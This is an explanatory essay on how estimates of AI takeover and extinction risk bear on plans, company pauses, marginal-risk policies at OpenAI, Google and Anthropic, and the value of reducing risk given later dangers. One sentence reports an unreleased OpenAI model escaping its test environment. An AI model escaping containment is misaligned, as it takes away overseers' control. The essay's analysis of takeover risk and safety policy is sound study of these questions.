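*AI 2040* recommends a single plan, but its six authors disagree widely about the danger. Hamamoto reports that Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, put the risk of takeover under Plan C at about 70%, Lifland and Dean at about 50%, Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%. Under Plan D, the estimates run from 45% for Greenblatt to 90% for Kokotajlo.

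They disagree much less about Plan A, where the individual estimates imply a takeover risk of between 19% and 30%. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would therefore lower the risk by 60 to 71 percentage points for Kokotajlo and by 15 to 26 for Greenblatt. Both reductions are large enough to justify great effort, so two people whose estimates for the race differ by a factor of two can back the same treaty.

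If Greenblatt's estimate is within that 19–30% range, he now considers Plan A considerably more dangerous than he did in 2025, when he put the risk at 7%, although the plan has changed too. Kokotajlo has put the chance of catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, which is below that range. He may have been using a different definition of failure, or assuming that governments carry out the plan well. On any of these figures, a plan that delays superintelligence by a decade still leaves a risk that most people would find alarming.

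Avoiding an AI takeover does not guarantee a good outcome either. Lifland gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover but only a 42% chance of a great future. The 30-point gap covers futures in which, for example, a few people use AI to gain lasting power over everyone else. Someone who cares mainly about extinction could therefore value the same plan very differently from someone who cares about the whole future.

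Part of the remaining risk is that the deal fails. Alexander, who helped write the scenario, thinks its greatest danger is going so slowly that the agreement falls apart. He points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades but had lapsed by 2026, and that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines how long each country would have to respond if the other secretly advanced during a pause. Cheaper monitoring and faster responses would let cooperation last longer, but a five-year pause could still outlast the time a country has to respond safely.

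One person might think that a lasting deal leaves a 10% risk and that a deal that collapses leaves the 75% risk of Plan D. If they put the total risk at 28%, they must think the deal has about a 28% chance of collapsing. Someone else might think the deal is certain to last but that the technical problem alone leaves a 28% risk. The first person should want better verification and the second more safety research, although they agree about the plan and its total risk.

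### What a six-week delay buys

Governments have not adopted anything like Plan A, but one company recently made a much smaller effort that others could quantify. In November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, delayed pretraining its next model until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay that followed up on his September call for a slowdown, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

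*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the pause in pretraining will last at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy it. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

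The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland reports that in the group's model, Anthropic's delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic did not stop its research, so most of the work that leads to better models continues.

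Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's post estimates what such waits would achieve if companies kept to them throughout the period when AI automates AI research. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days.

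| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock explain that a wait has a limited effect because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he thought he should have said 85 instead of 50.

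Greenblatt's figures give a rough idea of how much 2 or 3 days might lower the risk. The midpoint of Plan C's range of lead times is five and a half months, and the risk under Plan C is 25 percentage points lower than under Plan D. If every day of that lead reduced the risk equally, 2 to 3 days would lower it by 0.3 to 0.45 points. This is probably an overestimate, since much of Plan C's benefit seems to come from things other than time.

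Anthropic's decision could also reduce the risk without delaying capabilities. If better security stops a careless rival from stealing the model, or six weeks of alignment work fixes a serious flaw, the risk falls even if dangerous capabilities arrive just as soon. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, noted that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The estimate of 2 to 3 days leaves out these benefits.

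Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about what longer delays would achieve. In September, Amodei wrote that with "even an extra year or two", people "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Both could be right on Greenblatt's figures. Going from Plan D to Plan B lowers the risk from 45% to 13%, which is a great reduction but does not make the risk very low. Lifland reads Amodei as also believing that action within the United States could make the risk very small, and on that point they disagree.

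### Too hard, or safe by default

Some people expect much smaller reductions from safety work than Greenblatt or Lifland does. One group thinks the technical problem is too hard. *The Problem* (2025), by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, sets out MIRI's view that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". If someone with this view puts the risk without safety work at 99%, a research programme that halved the odds of extinction would lower it only to 98%.

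Others think AI will probably be safe whatever anyone does, because companies will fix problems as they appear or because AI will not become powerful enough to threaten humanity. If they put the risk without any safety effort at 1%, even a programme that removed the danger completely would lower it by only 1 percentage point. Both groups therefore expect the research to reduce the risk by about that much, even though one thinks disaster is almost certain and the other very unlikely.

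The pessimist and the optimist would disagree about how much a ban on superintelligence would help if everyone obeyed it. It would lower the risk by 99 percentage points for the pessimist and 1 for the optimist. Bensinger and colleagues think an aggressive enough policy can prevent a catastrophe. *Contra Scott on SURA* describes less extreme optimists, who expect AI to be "only" as important as the industrial revolution for now. They may want to share AI widely, so that no small group in one country decides who benefits. That policy could look reckless to anyone who expects superintelligence within three years.

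*AI 2040* takes a position between these groups. It argues that years of careful work can make AI much safer, but it is sympathetic to Plan S and allows that this might be better than its own Plan A. It still favors Plan A, partly on the grounds that even a well-run shutdown would probably collapse within a decade or so. Safety researchers would also have learned less by then, because they could not study more advanced systems. Someone who thinks that such research achieves little, or that a shutdown would last, has less reason to choose Plan A.

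### Better evidence about what effort achieves

These estimates of takeover risk are all judgments, because nobody has measured how often any plan prevents a takeover. They vary a lot even among people who spent a year on the same scenario. Lifland's estimate for Plan C is 60% in the supplement but about 50% in the scenario's appendix, although the two may define the plan slightly differently. He is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

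That ranking is better supported than the numbers, since general gloom about AI would raise the estimates for every plan. But all six authors could share a mistake about what more time or a treaty would achieve. The AI Futures Project checked some of its forecasts against events and found that, on quantitative measures, AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*. That result is little evidence of how accurate its takeover estimates are, since nobody can check those in the same way.

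Lifland's estimates go far beyond experience. Plan D involves 200 researcher-years of safety work, while Plan A involves a million, or 5,000 times as many. If the extra researchers accounted for the whole 47-point difference in risk between the plans, each of the little over twelve doublings would lower the risk by just under 4 points. But some of the difference comes from the additional computing power, time and openness in Plan A. Separate estimates of their effects would be much more useful to a government that could provide only some of them.

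A survey could ask researchers how likely extinction would be if developers had no lead, and then if they had a lead of three months, one year, three years or ten years, with everything else unchanged. Another question could keep the lead at one year and vary the share of computing power that developers use for safety. The answers would show whether people who disagree about the starting risk also disagree about how much extra time would lower it.

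In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), Larsen suggests writing equally detailed scenarios for rival plans. Most of these plans are so abstract that nobody has had to work out their trade-offs, and they may contain hidden difficulties or contradictions. Comparing one plan worked out year by year with several vague ones could mislead in either direction, because detail exposes problems but can also make a scenario seem more plausible than it is.

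Researchers could also run experiments in which they plant hidden flaws in each new generation of models and measure how many the same safety method finds. If the method caught 90% of the flaws in one generation, then 88% and 87% in the next two, extra years of safety work might be worth a lot. If it caught 90%, then 70%, then 45%, the pessimists would have a stronger case. A steady success rate would be less conclusive than a falling one, because a method can work on every model researchers can test and still fail on a superintelligence.

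## Whether to count one actor's effort or everyone's

Nobody can carry out a whole plan like Greenblatt's or Lifland's alone. A company can stop training its own models but not its rivals', so it has to compare a world in which it stops and they continue with one in which everybody continues. For a person, company or country acting alone, the baseline includes whatever everyone else is going to do. Governments negotiating a treaty are deciding what all its members will do, so their baseline includes only the behaviour of countries outside the treaty.

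### Three developers

Suppose three companies are developing superintelligence, and the risk of extinction depends on how many of them stop.

| Companies that stop | Risk of extinction | Reduction from the last one to stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – |
| One | 19% | 1 point |
| Two | 16% | 3 points |
| All three | 2% | 14 points |

A company that expects the other two to proceed can lower the risk by only 1 percentage point, while a treaty that stops all three lowers it by 18 points.

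Suppose also that each company that stops deprives the world of benefits as valuable as a 5-point cut in risk. If all three stop, the world loses benefits worth 15 points but avoids 18 points of risk, so stopping is worthwhile. But a company that expects even one rival to proceed would cut risk by at most 3 points by stopping, while depriving the world of benefits worth 5. All three companies could therefore proceed even if they care only about the good of the world and know it would be better for all of them to stop.

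Each company would gain 14 points by stopping if the other two also stopped, so reliable information about one another might be enough to get all three to stop. A company that cares more about profit might see its rivals' restraint as a chance to take the whole market. In that case, somebody would have to enforce an agreement.

The head of one of these companies can therefore consistently have a p(doom) of 20%, keep building, and ask governments to stop everyone.

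In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit rejected the idea that each member of a group achieves an equal share of the group's result. In one of his examples, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform, where their weight raises a lift. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people on your own. Your equal share of the hundred would be 25, but you should save the ten because the miners will be saved without you. Equal shares would also mislead the three companies. Each would get credit for 6 of the 18 points, which seems to justify a cost of 5, even though a company that stops alone lowers the risk by only 1 point.

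Parfit also thought it was a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither person made a difference to whether he died, but together they killed him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. On this view, a company cannot excuse its part in an AI race just by showing that the race would be almost as dangerous without it. But that doesn't mean the company should stop regardless of what its rivals do, because stopping alone might not make anyone safer.

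### The chance that one person makes the difference

Because one person usually has much less influence than a company, some people dismiss work on AI safety as a *Pascal's mugging*, a demand to act on a tiny chance of a vast payoff. A common reply is that the chance isn't tiny, because p(doom) is high. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that people who reply this way confuse the chance of a disaster with the chance that one person prevents it.

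He illustrates the difference with a story. At the end of time, God will flip a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is almost no chance that he can, but the stranger points out that a vast number of people would benefit. When you call this a Pascal's mugging, the stranger replies that it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50%. But that 50% chance is no reason to hand over your wallet, because the chance that paying him will change the outcome is still minuscule.

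Thornley nonetheless thinks AI safety work is not a Pascal's mugging, because the chance that one person makes the difference is high enough. The outcome is still open, and he estimates that his readers are at most about four steps from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence these leaders through a few other people.

The chance of influencing the leader depends heavily on the odds of persuasion at each step. If each person in a chain has a 10% chance of persuading the next, a message has a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting through four steps. At 1% per step, the chance is 1 in 100 million. The leader's decision also has to be the one that prevents extinction. Still, a 1-in-100-million chance of saving 8 billion people saves 80 lives on average, and that chance is far larger than any the stranger in the alley can offer.

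Readers of the post disagreed about whether other worthwhile activities also depend on tiny chances. One asked whether voting or seeking a breakthrough in cancer treatment is a Pascal's mugging. Another thought neither comparison worked well. Democracy functions only if most people vote, so each voter helps sustain it even without changing a result. Cancer research produces several useful breakthroughs every year, so a researcher has a decent chance of contributing to one. Someone else wondered how large a person's influence must be to justify a whole career, as opposed to an easy precaution like wearing a seatbelt.

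A more serious objection is that safety work can also raise the risk. The stranger in the alley will either help or do nothing, but a safety researcher might accidentally speed up dangerous AI. According to one reader, most people in the field think some respected projects increase the danger, but they disagree about which ones. If a person has a 1-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and a 0.8-in-a-million chance of causing it, the net chance of preventing it is only 1 in 5 million, and a small error in either estimate could make it negative. Knowing that p(doom) is high doesn't help identify the harmful projects.

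The result also depends on whether one person or a whole group is deciding. If 10,000 people working on AI safety together lower the risk by 1 percentage point, each lowers it by about 1 in a million on average. Someone who ignores chances that small would not join them, but a funder who could pay for the whole group would have a 1-in-100 chance of preventing extinction, which is far too large to be a case of Pascal's mugging. If all 10,000 people ignored their own small chances, the whole reduction would be lost. Parfit thought it was a mistake to ignore tiny chances when an act could affect a huge number of people or when many people face the same choice, and both conditions hold here.

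### Marginal risk in company policies

AI companies have to choose a baseline when they decide what safeguards a new model needs. In their policies, the *marginal risk* of a release is the risk it adds to what other companies' systems already allow. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's model, one company's refusal may only make the terrorist switch. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all take this into account in their published policies on severe risks, but in different ways.

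OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could greatly help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. The company promises not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the danger of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But another developer might release an equally capable system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may change the level of safeguards it requires of itself in that area, on three conditions:

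- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

Even when OpenAI does not use this clause, its safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' models when judging whether its safeguards are sufficient. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI was still using it on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the framework's highest danger level for cyberattacks.

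Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists rivals' safeguards among several factors in deciding whether to release a model that people could misuse. If similarly capable models have few safeguards, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The clause does not require Google to disclose when it relies on this reasoning or to stay safer than its rivals. Google does not list rivals' safeguards as a factor in releasing models that could automate AI research, but it may consider its protection against theft adequate if that protection matches what other companies do for similar models. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, Google still relies on its own judgement and has little accountability to outsiders.

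Anthropic made a larger change. In its original 2023 policy, it promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped this promise in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor quoted an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

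The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

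Anthropic can therefore go ahead with a model partly because other companies' models would pose similar risks anyway. If it does so when the industry-wide risk from such models is high, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the decision.

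Anthropic also makes some promises that depend on its competitors. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show they have catastrophic risk under control, it will match or exceed their efforts and delay its own work for as long as that takes. It will also delay if it is clearly in the lead, but only while its lead remains significant. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and it later delayed a training run although neither condition was met.

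If all three companies in the earlier example made promises like these, each would have a reason to stay careful once the others were. But the promises might never take effect, because each company could wait for strong evidence about the other two before acting.

### Small steps and a growing total

There is a good case for considering marginal risk when a safeguard works only if everyone adopts it. Google DeepMind (2025) makes this argument about security. If thieves can steal an equally capable model from a careless company, the careful company's defences do much less to protect the public. A strict safeguard can also stop honest users from doing useful work while dangerous users go elsewhere. And if the company that pauses did most of the industry's safety research, pausing might even raise the risk.

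The weakness of marginal risk is that several companies can use one another as an excuse. Suppose two companies are about to release models that could help terrorists make the same weapon. The risk of a catastrophe rises by 5 percentage points whether one company releases its model or both do. Each company expects the other to go ahead, so each calculates that its own release adds no risk. But together they add 5 points, much as Parfit's two gunmen together killed a man, even though he would still have died if either one had not fired.

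The total risk can also grow in small steps. If the risk of a catastrophe starts at 1% and ten releases each add half a percentage point, it ends at 6%. Each company could truthfully say that its release made little difference. If the policy is to judge each release against the current market, nobody has to justify the full increase of 5 points.

A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI already uses one to decide whether a model is dangerous in biology, comparing the help it could give a novice with what the tools available in 2021 could provide. A model can therefore count as dangerous even if ten other AI systems already offer the same help. Companies could also use a fixed year when deciding on safeguards, and publish the total rise in risk since then alongside the marginal risk of the new release. Anthropic has taken a step towards this by promising to acknowledge when its models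 pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

OpenAI's clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). Its three conditions provide some protection, especially the first, because a company that applied it honestly could not use a rival's carelessness to justify a large increase in risk. But the word "meaningfully" leaves room for many small increases. The promise to remain more protective than a rival is also weak if the rival has no safeguards, because almost any safeguard would then satisfy it. The company also decides how much risk its own product adds, although it stands to profit from a low estimate.

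### How rivals respond

The three-company example assumes that a company cannot influence the others by stopping. In reality, the others might stop too, ignore it or hurry to take its customers. The next table adds these responses and again counts a loss of 5 points for each company that stops.

| What the other two do when one company stops | Risk of extinction | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
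| Stop as well | 2% | 18 − 15 = 3 points |
| Carry on as before | 19% | 1 − 5 = −4 points |
| Race harder | 22% | −2 − 5 = −7 points |

If the others would either follow or carry on as before, stopping first is worthwhile when they are more than 57% likely to follow. If they would race harder when they don't follow, the chance has to be above 70%. A short trial pause is much easier to justify. If it sacrifices only half a point and achieves nothing unless the others respond by stopping for good, it is worthwhile when they are more than about 14% likely to do so.

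In August 2026, OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI later said that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026). This is some early evidence that restraint puts a company at a disadvantage, though it rests on OpenAI's own account.

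There is less evidence about whether one company's restraint leads others to show restraint. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* both note that agreement might be difficult.

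On 30 November, hours after Amodei published his essay on slowing down, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want shared standards partly so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Both companies may have been reacting to the same worries, rather than one's restraint encouraging the other's, because a few hours is very little time to write such a proposal. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's proposal was less specific than Anthropic's and did not mention government action. OpenAI does call for governments to change companies' incentives and help them monitor one another in a separate policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

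Researchers could get better evidence by comparing what rivals did before and after each pause. They could check whether rivals postponed training runs, brought releases forward, copied the new safeguards, or gained customers and staff. They would have to allow for other causes, since a frightening accident might make every company more careful at once. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause would look more reasonable if rivals usually carried on as before. But if they often slowed down too, a company that assumes its own restraint changes nothing would be underestimating its effect.

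Marginal risk also depends on what dangerous users do when a model refuses to help. Companies could look for evidence that people they have banned got the same help from a rival's model. If most did, weaker safeguards would add little risk. If most gave up or made slower progress, the safeguards would be preventing harm even though less careful companies offer similar models.

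## How later risks change the value of lowering this one

A safety policy is worth the amount it reduces the risk times the value of surviving, which depends partly on later risks. Humanity could survive the arrival of superintelligence and still die out a century later in an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, and the more likely that is, the less we gain by surviving now. Someone who thinks the world is very dangerous may therefore expect to gain less from a safety policy than someone who thinks it is fairly safe.

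### A constant risk in every century

The philosopher David Thorstad examines this problem in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a simple model by Toby Ord. Humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. Each century that it survives has a value of v, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

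v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) / r.

If the risk is 1% per century, the future is worth 99 centuries. If it is 20%, the future is worth only four.

Suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. It lowers the risk by f × r. If humanity survives this century, it gains v and then faces the same kind of future as before, so survival is worth v + v × (1 − r) / r, or v / r. The value of the policy is therefore

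f × r × v / r = f × v.

If every century carries the same extinction risk r, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth a tenth of a century, whether r is 1% or 20%. At 1%, the cut lowers the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, but survival is worth 100 centuries. At 20%, it lowers the risk by 2 points, but survival is worth only five centuries. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth just one century.

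If a policy instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is high. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a century if r is 1%, but a twentieth of a century if r is 20%.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) challenges the view that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable, far more so than fighting poverty or disease. People who hold this view often support it by arguing that the risk is very high. The paper points out that, in this model, a very high risk weakens the case for their view.

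The r in the model covers extinction from every cause, so the value of making AI safer also depends on how large the other risks are. Thorstad shows how much this can matter by revising a biosecurity estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In one of their models, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds the other risks to humanity and assumes that the programme protects only the present century, the cost rises to between $1,800 and $5,000 if the total risk is 1% per century, and to between $35,000 and $100,000 if it is 20%. By comparison, the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

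More optimistic assumptions about the future raise the value of a safety policy, but they raise it most for people who think the risk is low. Suppose the second century from now is twice as valuable as the first, the third three times as valuable, and so on. Cutting this century's risk by 10% is then worth 10 present-day centuries if the risk is 1% per century, and half a century if it is 20%. If all centuries are equally valuable but the policy cuts the risk by 10% in every one, it is worth about 11 centuries at 1% and just over half a century at 20%.

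A policy that permanently lowers the risk to a fixed level has about the same value wherever the risk starts, as Harris notes in *Summary*, an outline of Thorstad's paper. Holding the risk at 0.1% in every century would be worth 900 centuries to someone who puts today's risk at 1% per century, and 995 to someone who puts it at 20%. However, hardly any policy could plausibly do this.

### If the danger passes

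The model changes completely if the risk is high only for a while. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations go through a "time of perils", when they have powerful technologies but have not yet learned to manage them. Suppose the risk is r this century and falls to a much lower level, q, in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v / q instead of v / r, and the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is

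f × r × v / q.

This century's risk, r, no longer cancels out. If the risk in each later century, q, is 0.1%, a 10% cut in r is worth one century when r is 1% and 20 centuries when r is 20%.

This result depends on the danger passing soon. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk for dangerous periods of different lengths, after which the risk falls to 0.1% per century. The figures come from Thorstad's formula, but the only ones he publishes are some of those for a 20% risk.

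| Length of the dangerous period | Risk of 1% per century | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 1.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 centuries | 1.0 | 4.8 | 16.0 | 25.1 |
| 5 centuries | 1.0 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| 10 centuries | 0.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 20 centuries | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The value of cutting this century's extinction risk by a given fraction depends on how long the danger lasts. If it lasts one century, someone who puts the risk at 50% should value the cut ten times as much as someone who puts it at 5%. If it lasts five centuries with the same risk in each, the person who says 5% should value the cut more, because at 50% per century humanity will almost certainly die out before it reaches safety.

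Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first should spend a lot on surviving the weekend. The second has almost no chance of surviving the year, and would do better to spend the money on enjoying the time left.

### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough or soon enough. People who think it is high usually attribute it to new technologies, and future technologies will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect it to fall instead and finds none convincing.

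One proposed reason to expect a huge fall in risk is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes it will grow more patient, prudent and united, but Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a fall. China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's population, so even a government uniting the whole world would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either of them does. That might make safety up to seven times as important to it, which is far from enough to explain a huge fall in risk.

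Another reason to expect lower risk later is economic growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner has a model in which people value extra consumption less as they get richer, and also have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. In this model, the risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a time of perils. But consumption causes the risk in the model, whereas the dangers that worry most people come from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. And societies may spend less on safety than they should.

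The third is that people will settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks combined. A few colonists on Mars would probably not stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

The best reply is that a time of perils can matter even if it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk will fall to 0.1% after this century, and a 90% chance that it will stay where it is. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 0.2 centuries if the risk is 1%, but 2.1 centuries if it is 20%. The chance of such a fall would have to be tiny to restore Thorstad's result. If that chance were 0.1%, the cut would be worth 0.10 centuries at the lower risk and 0.12 at the higher.

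It is also a strong assumption that the risk stays constant. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, which would have been nearly impossible at a risk of 20% per century. If the risk is that high now, it must have risen recently, and there is no obvious reason for the rise to be permanent. People may also have to overcome many technological dangers only once, so a risk "per century" may be the wrong way to describe them.

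### Safe AI as the end of the danger

Thorstad leaves out one argument for a time of perils, which is that advanced AI could end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one entity that can manage every other risk. He explains in a footnote that this argument raises too many questions for a single paper. For people who fear AI, it is probably the most important argument for a time of perils.

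*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of risk. A *state risk*, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, adds up for as long as people remain vulnerable. A *step risk* comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. The total risk would probably stop rising afterward, because either a catastrophe would have happened or the superintelligence could prevent further risk.

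If this is right, the risk from AI fits the one-century row of the table, and its size matters a great deal. But a superintelligence that does what its developers want would not necessarily protect everyone from other dangers. To do that, it would need enough power to stop people from building engineered viruses or a second, more dangerous AI. If many countries and companies had safe systems of their own, new weapons might appear as fast as new defences, and the risk could stay high for centuries. Of two people who both put this century's risk at 20%, one who expects it to be high for only one century could value a 10% cut in it at 20 centuries, while one who expects it to stay high could value the same cut at a tenth of a century.

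The argument also gives a reason not to wait too long. A delay leaves more time to make AI safe, but the state risks add up in the meantime. Suppose that all other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, that safe AI would end them, and that safety research shrinks the risk from AI by a hundredth of its size each year. If the risk from AI is 50%, a year's delay lowers it by 0.5 percentage points, far more than the other dangers add. If it is 5%, a year's delay lowers it by only 0.05 points, less than the roughly 0.1 points that the other dangers add. Someone who wants to give humanity the best chance of survival should therefore wait in the first case, until the risk is about 9%, and build immediately in the second.

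### Other catastrophes and the safety budget

Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a government facing several dangers cannot decide how much to spend on protection against each one separately. The catastrophes in their model make people permanently poorer but do not kill everyone.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to strike at a known future date, and each would halve consumption. People can avert either one by giving up a share of their consumption, both now and at that date. With a risk aversion (γ) of 2, the largest shares worth giving up are:

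| What people avert | Largest share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|
| The only catastrophe they face | 33% |
| One of two catastrophes | 40% |
| Both of two catastrophes | 60% |

Whenever γ is above 1, the second catastrophe makes averting the first more valuable, because the second would leave people poorer and poorer people suffer more from a further loss. But averting both is worth less than twice 40%, because people who have paid once find it harder to pay again.

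Suppose averting each of two catastrophes costs 35% of consumption. If people face only one, they should let it happen, but if they face both, they should avert exactly one. After paying to avert the first, they should give up at most a third of what remains to avert the second, and averting it costs more than that. Martin and Pindyck also give an example with three catastrophes in which it is best to avert the two smaller ones and accept the largest.

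Other dangers therefore raise the value of averting a catastrophe in this model, where they make people poorer, but lower it in Thorstad's, where they kill people. Someone who survives AI but becomes poorer in a climate disaster still has a life to protect and needs what is left even more, whereas surviving AI does little for someone who then dies in a pandemic.

This interaction hardly matters when budgets are small. A government that spends 0.1% of GDP on AI safety can decide separately how much to spend on pandemics. But spending 15.8% of GDP on AI safety, which is optimal in Jones's model at a 1% risk, would leave noticeably less for everything else. Many small programmes can have the same effect when combined. If a country faces a large number of catastrophes, and averting each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, it should avert only 17 of them when γ is 2.

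### Russian roulette and the dead-anyway effect

The level of risk can also change how much people should pay for each percentage point of safety, even if they face no later risks. Money is usually worth less to people after their death than before it, so the more likely they are to die, the less they lose by spending it and the more they should pay to reduce the danger. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) call this the *dead-anyway effect* in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*.

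The economist Steven Landsburg illustrates the idea with a puzzle in *Another Rationality Test* (2011). Someone forces you to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. Would you pay more to remove both bullets from a gun that holds two, or one bullet from a gun that holds four? You should pay the same in each case if you have no heirs and your money is worthless once you die, conditions that *Zeckhauser's roulette* states. Most people, however, would pay more to remove both bullets from the gun that holds two.

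Three bullets stay in the second gun whether or not you pay. If one of them is about to fire, you will die anyway, so the money makes no difference. Your payment matters only if the gun stops at one of the other three chambers, one of which holds the bullet you can remove. In the first gun, your payment matters at all six chambers, two of which hold bullets you can remove. With both guns, you are paying to avoid a one-in-three chance of death in the cases where the payment matters.

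But removing two bullets from the first gun lowers your risk by 33 percentage points, while removing one from the second lowers it by only 17, so you should pay twice as much per point when the starting risk is higher. For small reductions, the amount you should pay per point is proportional to 1 / (1 − p), where p is the starting risk. Someone with a 50% chance of dying should pay 1.9 times as much per point as someone with a 5% chance, and someone with a 90% chance should pay 9.5 times as much.

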